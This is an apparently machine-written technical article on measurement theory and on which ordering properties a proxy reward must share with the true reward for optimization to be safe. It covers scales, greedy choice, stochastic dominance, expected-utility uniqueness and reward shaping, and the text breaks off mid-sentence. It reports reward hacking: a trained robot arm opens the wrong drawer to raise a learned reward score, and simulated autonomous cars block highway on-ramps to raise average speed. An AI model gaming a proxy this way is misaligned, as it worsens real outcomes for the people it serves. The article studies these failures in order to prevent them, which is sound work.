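# What ordinal properties a proxy reward must preserve for optimization to stay safe

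## Proxy rewards, rankings and scales of measurement

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, receives a number called a reward for the result, and changes so that behavior with high rewards becomes more frequent. Designers can seldom write a formula for the true reward, the quantity people want increased, so they usually train the system on a proxy reward instead. The proxy may be a hand-written measure, such as average speed on a road network, or a model trained on human judgments. Developers commonly check whether a proxy ranks good results above bad ones, but a proxy that does well on this check can still steer training toward bad results.

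In a robotics experiment reported in *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that looks at eight video frames of an attempt and estimates the probability that it succeeded. On the robot's attempts before training, Robometer scored the success above the failure in about 85% of success–failure pairs. Training the robot on Robometer's scores raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it pulled open the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left the rate of wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged.

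Results were worse in a more constrained version of the experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences that drive the robot's controller. In one run, the average Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 in 64 attempts and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. Robometer is good at telling a completed motion from a fumble but poor at telling which drawer moved, so training raised the score by making the robot move the wrong drawer more often.

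A proxy must preserve parts of the true reward's ordering if optimizing it hard is not to make true results worse. Which parts it must preserve depends on what the proxy ranks, how the optimizer uses the proxy's numerical values, and how far the optimization goes.

### Policies, optimization and overoptimization

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the system's action or response in each situation. A language model is a policy: for each prompt it assigns a probability to every possible response. Because a random policy earns different amounts on different occasions, researchers compare policies by expected total reward, which weights the reward of each possible course of events by its probability and adds up the results. For a system that gives a single response *y* to a prompt, this is

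V(π) = Σ π(y) r(y),

where π(y) is the probability of the response and r(y) its reward. In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, follow the usual convention of multiplying the reward at step *t* by γ^t, with γ at least 0 and below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

The base policy is the policy before optimization. The standard gauge of how far optimization has moved away from it is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence):

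KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)],

with π₀ the base policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy puts weight on responses that the base policy seldom gave. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat it as a budget: the optimizer may raise the proxy as much as it can without exceeding a fixed divergence. Since nobody can observe the true reward of a language model's answers directly, their experiments let a large reward model play its part, under the name of gold reward, and train smaller models as proxies.

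*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses, in which the proxy mixes the true reward with a spurious score that is very high for one rare response.

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The base policy's expected true reward is 0.74. With a KL budget of 0.47 nats, the policy with the highest expected proxy reward gives response A 89% of the time, and its expected true reward rises to 0.86. With no limit, the optimal policy for the proxy gives response C every time, and its KL divergence from the base policy is ln(1/0.02), or about 3.9 nats. The expected proxy reward rises again, from 0.61 to 0.64, but the true reward drops to 0.40.

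Aouad and colleagues define overoptimization as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. In the example, it begins somewhere past the 0.47-nat policy. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use the term reward hacking when the optimized policy earns less true reward than the base policy. An overoptimized policy may not meet this second definition, since it can be past its peak true reward and still beat the base policy. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, the proxy was average vehicle speed, the true reward was the negative of total commute time, and the base policy imitated human driving. Under unrestrained optimization, the autonomous cars learned to block the highway on-ramps, so that traffic already on the highway moved freely while everyone behind them waited. The median true reward fell from about −2,300 for the base policy to about −57,400.

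### Scales and what their numbers carry

A reward model outputs decimals, so it is tempting to do arithmetic with them. Measurement theory has long studied when such arithmetic is justified, but AI evaluation rarely engages with that work, a gap that Perrier (2025) criticizes in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*.

The starting point is an ordering of things by some attribute. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, require two properties of it: any two things must be comparable, and if *a* ranks at least as high as *b*, and *b* as *c*, then *a* must rank at least as high as *c*. Numbers represent the ordering when *a* gets at least as large a number as *b* exactly in those cases where *a* ranks at least as high. Many assignments of numbers pass this condition. An admissible transformation is a change from one acceptable assignment to another, one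 that keeps everything the scale represents. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by how much freedom such changes have. Leaving aside numbers that serve only as labels, he had these types:

| Scale | Admissible transformations | Example | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Which of two is greater |
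| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Which of two differences is greater |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | Length, mass | How many times greater |

The type of scale depends as much on the measuring procedure as on the attribute being measured. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which ones scratch which others, so it gives only their order of hardness. Other hardness tests allow a ratio scale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Similarly, a reward of 0.62 may record a measured amount or only a position in a ranking, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

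Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned the classification into a test. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true. If today's high is 110 degrees Fahrenheit and yesterday's was 100, the ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius it is 1.15. Statements about the ratio of two temperatures therefore fail the test, but statements about the ratio of two temperature differences pass. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, restate the test and add that a statement can be meaningful without being true. For example, "I weigh 1,000 times what I did a year ago" is false, but it is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds.

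For rewards, the statistic that matters is the mean. Suppose one policy produces responses graded 1, 2 and 5, and another produces responses graded 2, 3 and 4. The second policy has the higher median (3 against 2) and the higher mean (3 against 2.67). Relabeling the 5 as 10 is a strictly increasing transformation, so it preserves the ranking of the responses. The medians are unchanged, but the first policy now has the higher mean (4.33 against 3). Changing only the unit and zero point, for example by replacing every original grade *x* with 10*x* + 7, never changes which policy has the higher mean. Comparing means is therefore meaningful on an interval scale but not on an ordinal one.

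Expected reward is a mean, so it depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. If the proxy's numbers convey only order, then which policy has the higher expected reward can depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

Some criticisms of the test are fair. Roberts and colleagues report Michell's objection that the word "meaningless" encourages people to discard statements they should sometimes keep, and Falmagne and Narens's objection that the general definition is imprecise. Stevens himself granted averages of ordinal data "a kind of pragmatic sanction", because they often lead to fruitful results. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) also object to the scale types, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. More recently, Larroulet Philippi argued in *On Measurement Scales* that, given what researchers believe about their measurements, the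 line between ordinal and interval is too coarse and the rules built on it are too restrictive. Rizza (2025) replies that this and other recent assessments separate measurement theory from the scientific work that gave it its purpose.

Roberts and colleagues reply that, whatever one thinks of the word, invariance is widely agreed to be desirable. That is enough for judging a proxy, because a conclusion about which policy is better should not change when someone relabels the scores without losing information. Suppes and Zinnes also allowed for the middle ground that critics ask for, a scale that is approximately interval. On such a scale, once two reference points are fixed, every acceptable assignment of numbers is within some error ε of every other. If two means differ by more than 2ε under one assignment, the same mean is higher under all of them, so partial knowledge of sizes still supports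 some conclusions.

### What a proxy can rank

A proxy and a true reward may rank one kind of object the same way and another kind differently. The simplest kind is a single outcome or response, which the outcome order ranks by reward without averaging.

A proxy reward can rank every outcome correctly and still misrank gambles, which are random mixtures of outcomes. Expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, ranks gambles by their average reward. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 6 and 10 and proxy rewards of 0, 3 and 10. The outcomes are in the same order under both rewards, and an even gamble between the first and the last averages 5 under both. But the middle outcome is better than the gamble under the true reward (6 against 5) and worse under the proxy (3 against 5).

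Training selects policies, and the policy order ranks them by expected total reward. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes the link to mixtures explicit: if a policy follows one rule with probability λ and another with probability 1 − λ, its value is the average of the two rules' values with the same weights. For a model that answers a single prompt once, policies and mixtures of responses are the same thing. A robot's policies can produce only some mixtures, because physics and the layout of the room limit what it can do. If no available policy produces the gamble above, disagreement about it does no harm. Agreement on the available policies can therefore be easier to get than agreement on every conceivable mixture, but it is still demanding, because the two rewards in an unhackable pair never rank two policies in strictly opposite ways.

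### Scores for agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs that the proxy ranks in the same order as the true reward. The 85% for Robometer is a version of it called the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which uses only pairs of one success and one failure and counts a tie as half. Luo and colleagues show that it averages over kinds of failure. Before training, the robot's 512 attempts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 other failures. Robometer ranked successes correctly against the other failures about 91% of the time, but against wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The other failures supplied 83% of the pairs, so the average was 85%.

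Accuracy also depends on where the pairs come from. In the three-response example, the proxy ranks the worst response, C, first, so it gets only one pair right, A over B. Its accuracy is 33% if each pair counts once, but 92% if pairs of different responses are drawn from the base policy, which hardly ever produces C. The choice of pairs matters in practice too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models for language models and found that accuracy on a separate benchmark was much less predictive of results after training than accuracy on examples from the training prompts.

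Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kendall's version subtracts the share of pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order, so without ties it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Neither changes under a strictly increasing transformation of the scores. But Stevens held that rank-order correlation requires an interval scale, because it treats the step from first to second as equal to the step from fiftieth to fifty-first. His objection matters for optimization. If a proxy orders 100 responses perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, its pairwise accuracy is 98% and its Spearman correlation is 0.94, but an optimizer that returns the top-scoring response will return the worst one.

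Optimization is safe if it leaves expected true reward no lower than the base policy's. For a given optimizer, a form of agreement between the proxy and the true reward is sufficient if optimization is safe for every proxy that has it, and necessary if optimization is safe only for proxies that have it. A score for agreement is misleading if it is high for a proxy that is unsafe to optimize.

If an optimizer can pick any single response and takes the one with the highest proxy reward, it is sufficient for the proxy and true rewards to agree on the whole order of outcomes. Such full agreement is far from necessary. In the three-response example, moving C below A would be enough, whether C ends up above or below B. But agreement on outcomes is no longer sufficient when the same optimizer chooses between the gamble and the certain middle outcome described earlier, with a base policy that always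 takes the middle outcome. The optimizer then gives up a true reward of 6 for one of 5.

Whether Robometer's 85% was misleading in the main drawer experiment depends on how much harm pulling the wrong drawer does. If a success scores 1 and every failure scores 0, training improved the robot. If pulling the wrong drawer does as much harm as opening the right one does good, the gain of 10.2 points and the loss of 10.9 nearly cancel. If it does more harm than that, the trained robot is worse than the untrained one.

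## Choices that depend on order alone, and choices that need sizes

In the drawer experiment, whether training helped depended on the size of a harm, but for some choices size makes no difference. An optimizer that simply picks the highest score needs only the order of the scores. Most optimizers add or average scores first, and then the gaps between scores can decide the result.

### Picking one option

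Suppose an optimizer picks the option with the highest score from a fixed menu. Let r(x) be the score of option x, and let f be any strictly increasing function, so that f(a) > f(b) whenever a > b. Replacing every score r(x) with f(r(x)) doesn't change which options are best. If x* is a best option, then r(x*) ≥ r(x) for every x on the menu, so f(r(x*)) ≥ f(r(x)) and x* is still a best option. No worse option can tie with it, because if r(x) < r(x*), then f(r(x)) < f(r(x*)).

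Economists have long relied on this fact, which Katzner, in *Measurement Scales and Optimization in Economics*, traces to Irving Fisher in 1892. The theory of consumer demand can treat utility as purely ordinal because any increasing transformation of utility leaves the same basket of goods ranked highest.

If a proxy reward and the true reward have the same best options on every possible menu, they must rank all options in the same order, because every pair of options is itself a menu.

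The word "strictly" matters because ties can change which option the optimizer returns. Suppose three options score 3, 8 and 9, and a designer caps all scores at 8. The cap never ranks a worse option above a better one, but it ties the top two, so the optimizer may return the one that originally scored 8.

The proof also assumes that the optimizer compares the scores themselves. Katzner shows what can go wrong when an ordinal variable is instead an input to the function being maximized. In his example, an analyst looks for the level of effort that maximizes output, but effort is measured only on an ordinal scale. Unless the formula for output is adjusted to match, renumbering the effort levels can change which one comes out best, and under some numberings no maximum exists. Subtracting costs from an ordinal reward creates a similar problem. An option with a score of 4 and a cost of 3 nets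 1, and loses to an option with a score of 2 and no cost. If the 4 becomes a 10, the order of the scores stays the same, but the first option nets 7 and wins.

### Picking several items

Order alone can be enough even when an optimizer maximizes a sum of values. Suppose it must pick exactly *k* items from a list to get the highest total value. If it leaves out an item that ranks above one it picked, swapping the two raises the total, whatever the sizes of the values. The best selection is therefore the top *k* items in the ranking.

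When the optimizer has a budget, the order of the items' values may not determine the best choice. Suppose the budget is 2, item A has value 3 and costs 2, and items B and C each have value 2 and cost 1. The optimizer can choose either A alone, for a total value of 3, or B and C together, for a total of 4, so it should choose B and C. If A's value rises to 5, the order stays the same, with A first and B and C tied, but A alone becomes the best choice.

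Klamroth, Stiglmayr and Sudhoff deal with the structure that separates these two problems in *Multi-objective Matroid Optimization with Ordinal Weights* (2021). A matroid is a list of items together with a rule about which sets of them are allowed, and the rule must have three properties:

1. The empty set is allowed.
2. Every subset of an allowed set is allowed.
3. If one allowed set has fewer items than another, the smaller set can take in some item from the larger one and still be allowed.

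The rule "at most *k* items" has all three properties. The budget rule lacks the third, because {A} has fewer items than {B, C}, but adding either B or C to {A} brings the cost to 3, which is over budget.

On a matroid, a greedy method goes down the ranking from the best item and takes each one the rule still allows. Klamroth and colleagues prove that this gives the best full-sized set from order alone. Suppose the greedy set and any other full-sized set are each listed from best item to worst. If the other set had the better item in some place *i*, then by the third property one of its first *i* items could join the first *i* − 1 greedy picks. But that item ranks above the greedy method's *i*-th pick, so the method would have reached it earlier and taken it, which is a contradiction. The greedy set is therefore at least as good in every place, so its total is at least as high under every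 increasing numbering.

In one of their examples, a planner wants to build a cable network that connects every location without loops. The planner sorts the possible links into those easy to build, those that would cause some traffic jams, and those that would disrupt public transport. Sets of links without loops form a matroid, so the planner can find the best network without deciding how many traffic jams are as bad as one disrupted tram line.

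A cyclist choosing a route isn't so lucky. Klamroth, Stiglmayr and Sudhoff (2022), in *Ordinal Optimization Through Multi-objective Reformulation*, compare two routes made up of good, medium and bad stretches of road. Route 1 has one good stretch and one bad one, and route 2 has two good stretches and one medium one. Two cyclists agree that good is better than medium and medium better than bad, but they assign different penalties:

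| | Good | Medium | Bad | Route 1 total | Route 2 total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First cyclist | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Second cyclist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The first cyclist should take route 2 and the second should take route 1, so the shared order doesn't determine which route is better.

An optimal choice is meaningful, in the sense of the previous section, if it stays optimal under every admissible transformation of the data. *Optimization under ordinal scales* (Pekeč, 1997) shows more generally that if the data are ordinal and a meaningful optimal choice exists, the greedy method finds it for a wide range of objectives. For these objectives, if the greedy choice isn't optimal under the numbers at hand, then no choice is optimal under every numbering that keeps the order. In the budget example, the greedy method takes A, which is worse than B and C under the original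 values.

An interval scale would not be enough for the budget example either. In *Scalings in Linear Programming* (1996), Pekeč proved that changing the unit never changes which choice has the highest total. The same holds for every change of zero point if and only if all feasible choices contain the same total amount. Taking exactly *k* items meets that condition, but the budget rule doesn't, because one option has one item and the other has two. Subtracting 2 from every value turns 3, 2 and 2 into 1, 0 and 0, and A now wins by 1 to 0. Choosing under a budget therefore requires a ratio scale, on which only the unit is arbitrary.

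Mahadev, Pekeč and Roberts (1995), in *Single Machine Scheduling with Earliness and Tardiness Penalties*, found the same kind of reversal in a standard operations research problem. A single machine processes jobs one at a time, and each early or late job incurs a penalty. An optimal schedule can stop being optimal when the planner measures the penalties on a different, equally acceptable scale. *On the meaningfulness of optimal solutions to scheduling problems* (1998) points out that this can happen when the penalties stand for lost goodwill or customer satisfaction and both the unit and the zero point of the scale change.

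Suppose one schedule makes a single job late, at a penalty of 5, and another makes two jobs late, at a penalty of 2 each. The second schedule has the lower total penalty, 4 compared with 5. If the planner adds 2 to every job's lateness penalty, the second schedule's total rises to 8 and the first's to 7, so the first schedule now has the lower total.

Choosing by order alone can still limit the loss. In the budget example, if all values are positive, A alone is worth at least half of the best total, because B and C each rank below A and so together can't be worth more than twice as much. Taking B and C has no such guarantee, since A might be worth a thousand times as much as either. *Utilitarians Without Utilities* (2017) proves a similar bound for a family of network problems in which each node may have at most *b* connections. A greedy method that uses only rankings always achieves at least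 1/(*b* + 1) of the highest possible total, which is half when each node may have only one connection. For a proxy, a bound like this limits how far the result can fall short of the best one, but it doesn't ensure that the result is better than the base policy's.

### Rewards added over time

In a task with many steps, the optimizer adds up the rewards from each step. Suppose one course of action earns rewards of 3 and 3, and another earns 5 and 0. The optimizer chooses the first, because its total is 6 rather than 5. Squaring each reward keeps the single-step rewards in the same order, because squaring is strictly increasing on nonnegative numbers. But the totals become 18 and 25, so the optimizer now chooses the second course of action.

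With discounting, squaring the rewards still reverses the choice for any discount factor γ between 2/3 and 1. If the second step counts for γ times as much as the first, the original totals are 3 + 3γ and 5, so the first course of action is better when γ is above 2/3. After squaring, the totals are 9 + 9γ and 25, and the second is better for every γ below 1.

Squaring the totals instead of the steps would have left the ranking unchanged, since 36 is still more than 25. Each whole course of action then counts as a single option, so the proof for single options applies. Ranking whole courses of action correctly is therefore enough for a proxy to pick the best one. A proxy that only ranks single steps correctly can still pick the wrong one, because it may misjudge how much a very good step is worth relative to several decent ones. A similar problem arises when a model answers many prompts, since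 ranking the answers within each prompt doesn't show how large a gain on one prompt would make up for a loss on another.

Pekeč's condition on zero points also applies here. Suppose one course of action ends after one step with a reward of 3, and another lasts two steps with a reward of 1 at each. The shorter one has the higher total, 3 to 2. If a designer adds 2 to the reward for every step, the longer one has the higher total, 6 to 5, because its total includes the bonus twice. When every course of action lasts the same number of steps, the total bonus is the same for each and the ranking doesn't change. Interval-scale rewards are therefore enough for comparing totals over a fixed number of steps, but not when the system's behavior affects how long the task lasts.

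### Gambles and stochastic dominance

When outcomes depend on chance, choices depend on average reward, so a proxy can misrank gambles, as in the previous section. How many it misranks depends on its reward values. Let the true rewards be 0, 6 and 10 again, let the proxy rewards be 0, 4 and 10, and consider a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst one otherwise. Its average is 10*p* under both rewards. The gamble ranks above the middle outcome when *p* is above 0.6 under the true reward, and when *p* is above 0.4 under the proxy. The two rankings therefore disagree when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6, which includes an even gamble. Moving the proxy's middle value from 4 toward 6 narrows this range, but if the endpoints stay at 0 and 10, the disagreement disappears only when the middle value is exactly 6.

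For other pairs of gambles, the order of the outcomes is enough to determine the choice. Suppose the first gamble gives the worst, middle and best outcomes with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the second gives them with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The first has the higher chance of at least the middle outcome (0.8 against 0.7) and the higher chance of the best one (0.5 against 0.3). So it has the higher average under every numbering that keeps the order.

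This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if, for every outcome level, it is at least as likely to reach that level or a better one. According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, researchers used the idea in various forms as early as 1932 but have developed and applied it widely only since 1969–1970.

Dominance is exactly the comparison on which all increasing numberings agree. To see why, number the outcomes 1 to *n* from worst to best, let u₁ < u₂ < … < uₙ be their rewards, and let Pᵢ be the chance of getting outcome *i* or a better one. The average reward is then

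E[u] = u₁ + (u₂ − u₁)P₂ + (u₃ − u₂)P₃ + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)Pₙ.

The gambler always gets u₁, and gets each further gap with the probability of reaching at least that level. Every gap is positive, so if the first gamble's Pᵢ is at least as high as the second's at every level, its average is also at least as high, whatever the sizes of the gaps. Conversely, if the first gamble has a lower Pᵢ at even one level, the second has the higher average when the gap at that level is large enough and the others are small enough. The MIT lecture notes *Stochastic Dominance* prove the equivalence for continuous amounts of wealth, allowing rewards that stay flat over some ranges. Lecture notes from Princeton extend the converse to strictly increasing rewards by giving the flat parts a very small slope.

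Klamroth, Stiglmayr and Sudhoff use the same decomposition for the cycling routes, with counts in place of probabilities. One route is at least as good as another under every numbering exactly when, for each category of road, it has no more stretches in that category or a worse one than the other route does. Route 1 has fewer stretches in total but more bad ones, so neither route is at least as good as the other under every numbering. Order alone doesn't rank the middle outcome and the even gamble for a similar reason. The middle outcome is more likely to avoid the worst result (1 against 0.5) but less likely to give the best one (0 against 0.5).

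If the proxy ranks outcomes correctly, an optimizer that only moves probability from lower-ranked outcomes to higher-ranked ones can't reduce the expected true reward. Each move produces a policy whose outcomes stochastically dominate those of the previous policy. Maximizing the expected proxy reward can reduce the expected true reward, because the optimizer may raise the chance of the worst outcome in order to raise the chance of the best one. Whether that change helps depends on the sizes of the true rewards.

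Partial knowledge of sizes can settle some of the cases that dominance leaves open. Suppose the outcomes are amounts of money and each extra dollar adds no more reward than the one before. MIT's notes show that adding risk to a gamble without changing its average amount then never raises its expected reward. For every reward function of this shape, receiving 5 dollars for certain is therefore at least as good as an even gamble on 0 and 10 dollars. If a proxy and the true reward both have this shape, they will never strictly disagree on such a comparison, even if their exact values are quite different.

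An optimizer could also avoid averages. In *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, Marichal and Mesiar survey ways to summarize several ordinal values with one. The median, the minimum, the maximum and any other fixed position in the sorted list are acceptable. They also show that the continuous summaries that respect every increasing relabeling are exactly those built from minimum and maximum operations. An optimizer that judged each policy by its worst possible outcome, or by its median outcome, would thus need only the order of outcomes.

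But an optimizer that ignores sizes can misjudge risk. If it looked only at medians, it would treat a gamble with a 51% chance of the middle outcome and a 49% chance of the worst as equal to getting the middle outcome for certain. If it looked only at the worst possible outcome, it would make the opposite mistake and rate a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of the worst outcome no higher than a policy that always produces it.

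### Agreement on every gamble

Averages are the standard choice in spite of their need for sizes, and the usual justification comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem concerns someone's preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities over a fixed set of outcomes. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, states it with four axioms. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, are the requirements that Luce and Suppes place on any ordering, here applied to lotteries. The other two concern mixtures:

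- **Continuity:** if *p* is better than *q* and *q* better than *r*, some mixture of *p* and *r* is better than *q*, and some other mixture of them is worse.
- **Independence:** if *p* is better than *q*, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves the first mixture better than the second.

If preferences meet all four conditions, each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that one lottery is preferred to another exactly when its average utility is higher. Li wrote proofs of this and the accompanying uniqueness result in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step.

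Uniqueness is the part that matters for proxies. It implies that if two utility functions rank every lottery the same way, and not all lotteries are equally good, then one is a positive affine transformation of the other, so v = αu + β with α > 0. As Airiau and Grandi note in *Uncertainty & Decision*, this makes utility an interval scale. Ranking all lotteries fixes utility except for its unit and zero point, while ranking only the outcomes allows any increasing transformation.

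Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, gives a short proof. In outline, let *w* be the worst outcome and *b* the best. For any other outcome *x*, define

λ = (u(x) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)).

Under u, getting *x* for certain is as good as a gamble that gives *b* with probability λ and *w* otherwise. If v ranks every gamble as u does, the two are also equally good under v, so v(x) = λv(b) + (1 − λ)v(w). Substituting the formula for λ gives v(x) = αu(x) + β, where α = (v(b) − v(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)) and β = v(w) − αu(w).

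With true rewards of 0, 6 and 10, the middle outcome is as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, so λ is 0.6. To rank every gamble correctly, a proxy that gives the worst outcome 20 and the best 40 must give the middle one 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 20 = 32. The proxy's values are then twice the true rewards plus 20.

Making fewer distinctions doesn't keep a coarse proxy from disagreeing with the true reward about gambles. Denti shows that if one gamble is at least as good as another under the proxy whenever it is under the true reward, then the proxy either ranks all gambles exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equal. For example, a pass/fail proxy that gives the three outcomes 0, 10 and 10 never puts a worse outcome above a better one. But a gamble with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst averages 9 under both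 rewards, while the middle outcome is worth 10 under the proxy and only 6 under the true reward. An optimizer using the proxy would turn down the gamble when it should take it.

Independence is often the most controversial of the axioms. Li cites the Allais paradox, in which people's choices between gambles can violate it. If people's preferences do violate independence, the designer has a harder problem, because no assignment of numbers to outcomes could make average reward match those preferences on every gamble. That possibility is a serious objection to assuming that a true reward always exists, but it doesn't affect the uniqueness result for a given pair of rewards, because the proof uses only the fact that the optimizer averages both.

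When a system has fewer gambles available, a wider range of proxy values ranks its choices correctly. Suppose a robot can get the middle outcome for certain or take one of two gambles, which give the best outcome with probability 0.3 and 0.7 respectively and the worst one otherwise. With the endpoints at 0 and 10, any proxy value strictly between 3 and 7 for the middle outcome ranks these three choices correctly, including the value of 4 that failed on the even gamble. A matching uniqueness result holds for policies, with the set of policies available to the system in place of the set of all gambles.

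## Reward functions that rank every policy the same way

A proxy that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward is safe to optimize by any method, because any change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward also raises the expected true reward. Many reward functions meet this standard for a given task, and some rank individual steps in the opposite order from the true reward.

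### Visit counts

The standard model of a task with many steps is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*. A reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition. The return is the total discounted reward over a whole sequence of transitions. Unless noted otherwise, the results below assume that there are finitely many states and actions, the task never ends, and every state is reachable.

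In a simple example, a robot starts at a dock. At each step it either stays there or drives to a field, where it remains permanently. The true reward is 1 for each step at the dock, 0 for the drive and 3 for each step in the field, and the discount factor γ is 0.5.

The discounted visit count of a transition is the expected number of times it happens, with an occurrence at step *t* counting as γ^t:

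η(s, a, s′) = Σ γ^t P(the transition from s to s′ under a happens at step t).

| Policy | Count: step at dock | Count: drive | Count: step in field | Expected return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Leave with probability 1/2 at each step | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 8/3 |

Multiplying each count by its reward and adding up gives the expected return:

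J(π) = Σ η(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′).

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) uses this formula to separate the counts from their weights. The policy and the environment determine the counts, and the reward function determines only the weights, so expected return is linear in the counts.

The counts in the last row are one third of the first row plus two thirds of the second, so leaving at random has the same value as deciding once, at the start, whether to stay forever (probability 1/3) or leave immediately (probability 2/3). More generally, for any two policies and any proportion, some policy has exactly their counts mixed in that proportion. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that the counts of all policies together form a polytope, a solid shape with flat faces and finitely many corners.

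### Why the order of policies fixes relative sizes

Policies can be mixed like gambles, so the uniqueness argument for gambles also applies to policies, with the best and worst policies replacing the best and worst outcomes. If two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, put all policies in the same order and don't rank them all equal, their expected returns satisfy J₂ = αJ₁ + β for some constants α > 0 and β.

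So a proxy that ranks all policies correctly also gets the relative sizes of their expected returns right. How strict this requirement is depends on how many policies there are. The robot's policies all lie on a line between staying and leaving at once, so any two reward functions that prefer leaving agree on the whole order. If the robot could also drive to a workshop, for an expected return of 2.6, it could match that value by leaving for the field with probability 3/7 at each step. A proxy that gives 10 to always staying and 20 to leaving for the field at once must then give the workshop exactly 16 to keep the tie. If the proxy only had to rank the three non-random policies correctly, any value between 10 and 20 would do.

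### Changes that keep the policy order

Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a fixed environment if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of multiplication by a positive constant, potential shaping, and redistribution over next states.

Potential shaping comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). A designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward to

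R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms telescope. Over the first *T* steps, their discounted sum is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γ^TΦ(s_T) − γ^(T−1)Φ(s_(T−1))) = γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first remaining term shrinks to zero as *T* grows, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the policy can't influence. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount.

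A proxy can rank single steps backwards and still rank every policy correctly. Suppose the robot's dock has potential 0 and the field has potential 6. A step at the dock still earns 1, but the drive now earns 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3 and a step in the field earns 3 + 0.5 × 6 − 6 = 0. The true reward ranks a step in the field first and the drive last, and the shaped reward reverses this order. Every policy keeps the same expected return because the drive and the field always have equal counts.

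Adding a constant *c* to the reward at every step is a special case, with the same potential c/(γ − 1) in every state. It can still change the ranking of policies if the task can end, as in the earlier example, where a bonus of 2 per step made a longer course of action win. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require terminal states to have potential zero, which rules out using the same nonzero potential everywhere.

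The same paper introduced redistribution over next states. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. A reward of 2 for reaching X and 0 for reaching Y averages 1, and so does a reward of 1 for reaching either state. A policy can choose the action but not which state follows, so swapping one reward for the other does not change any policy's expected return. More generally, the rewards for a state and action can change in any way that preserves their average over next states. Rewards for transitions that never happen can change freely.

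Skalse and Abate prove that no other changes preserve the ranking of policies, starting from J₂ = αJ₁ + β. Scaling R₁ by α and shaping it with potential −β at the starting states gives a reward function with the same expected return as R₂ for every policy. The rest of the proof shows that two reward functions with identical expected returns differ only by shaping and redistribution. After redistribution reduces each reward function to one average per state and action, those with identical expected returns form a space of |S| − 1 dimensions, where |S| is the number of states. Shaping with an average starting potential of zero produces a space of the same dimension inside it, so the two spaces are the same.

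A reward function can change a lot without changing how it ranks policies. With 10 states and 4 actions, it has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 values. Redistribution can vary these along 360 dimensions without affecting the ranking, and shaping along 10 more. That leaves 30 dimensions, and their overall scale doesn't affect the ranking either.

### Changes that keep only the best policies

An optimizer that always finds a best policy needs less. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe the exact class of changes that preserve the set of optimal policies. Pick any new value ψ(s) for each state. Then choose rewards so that, for every action,

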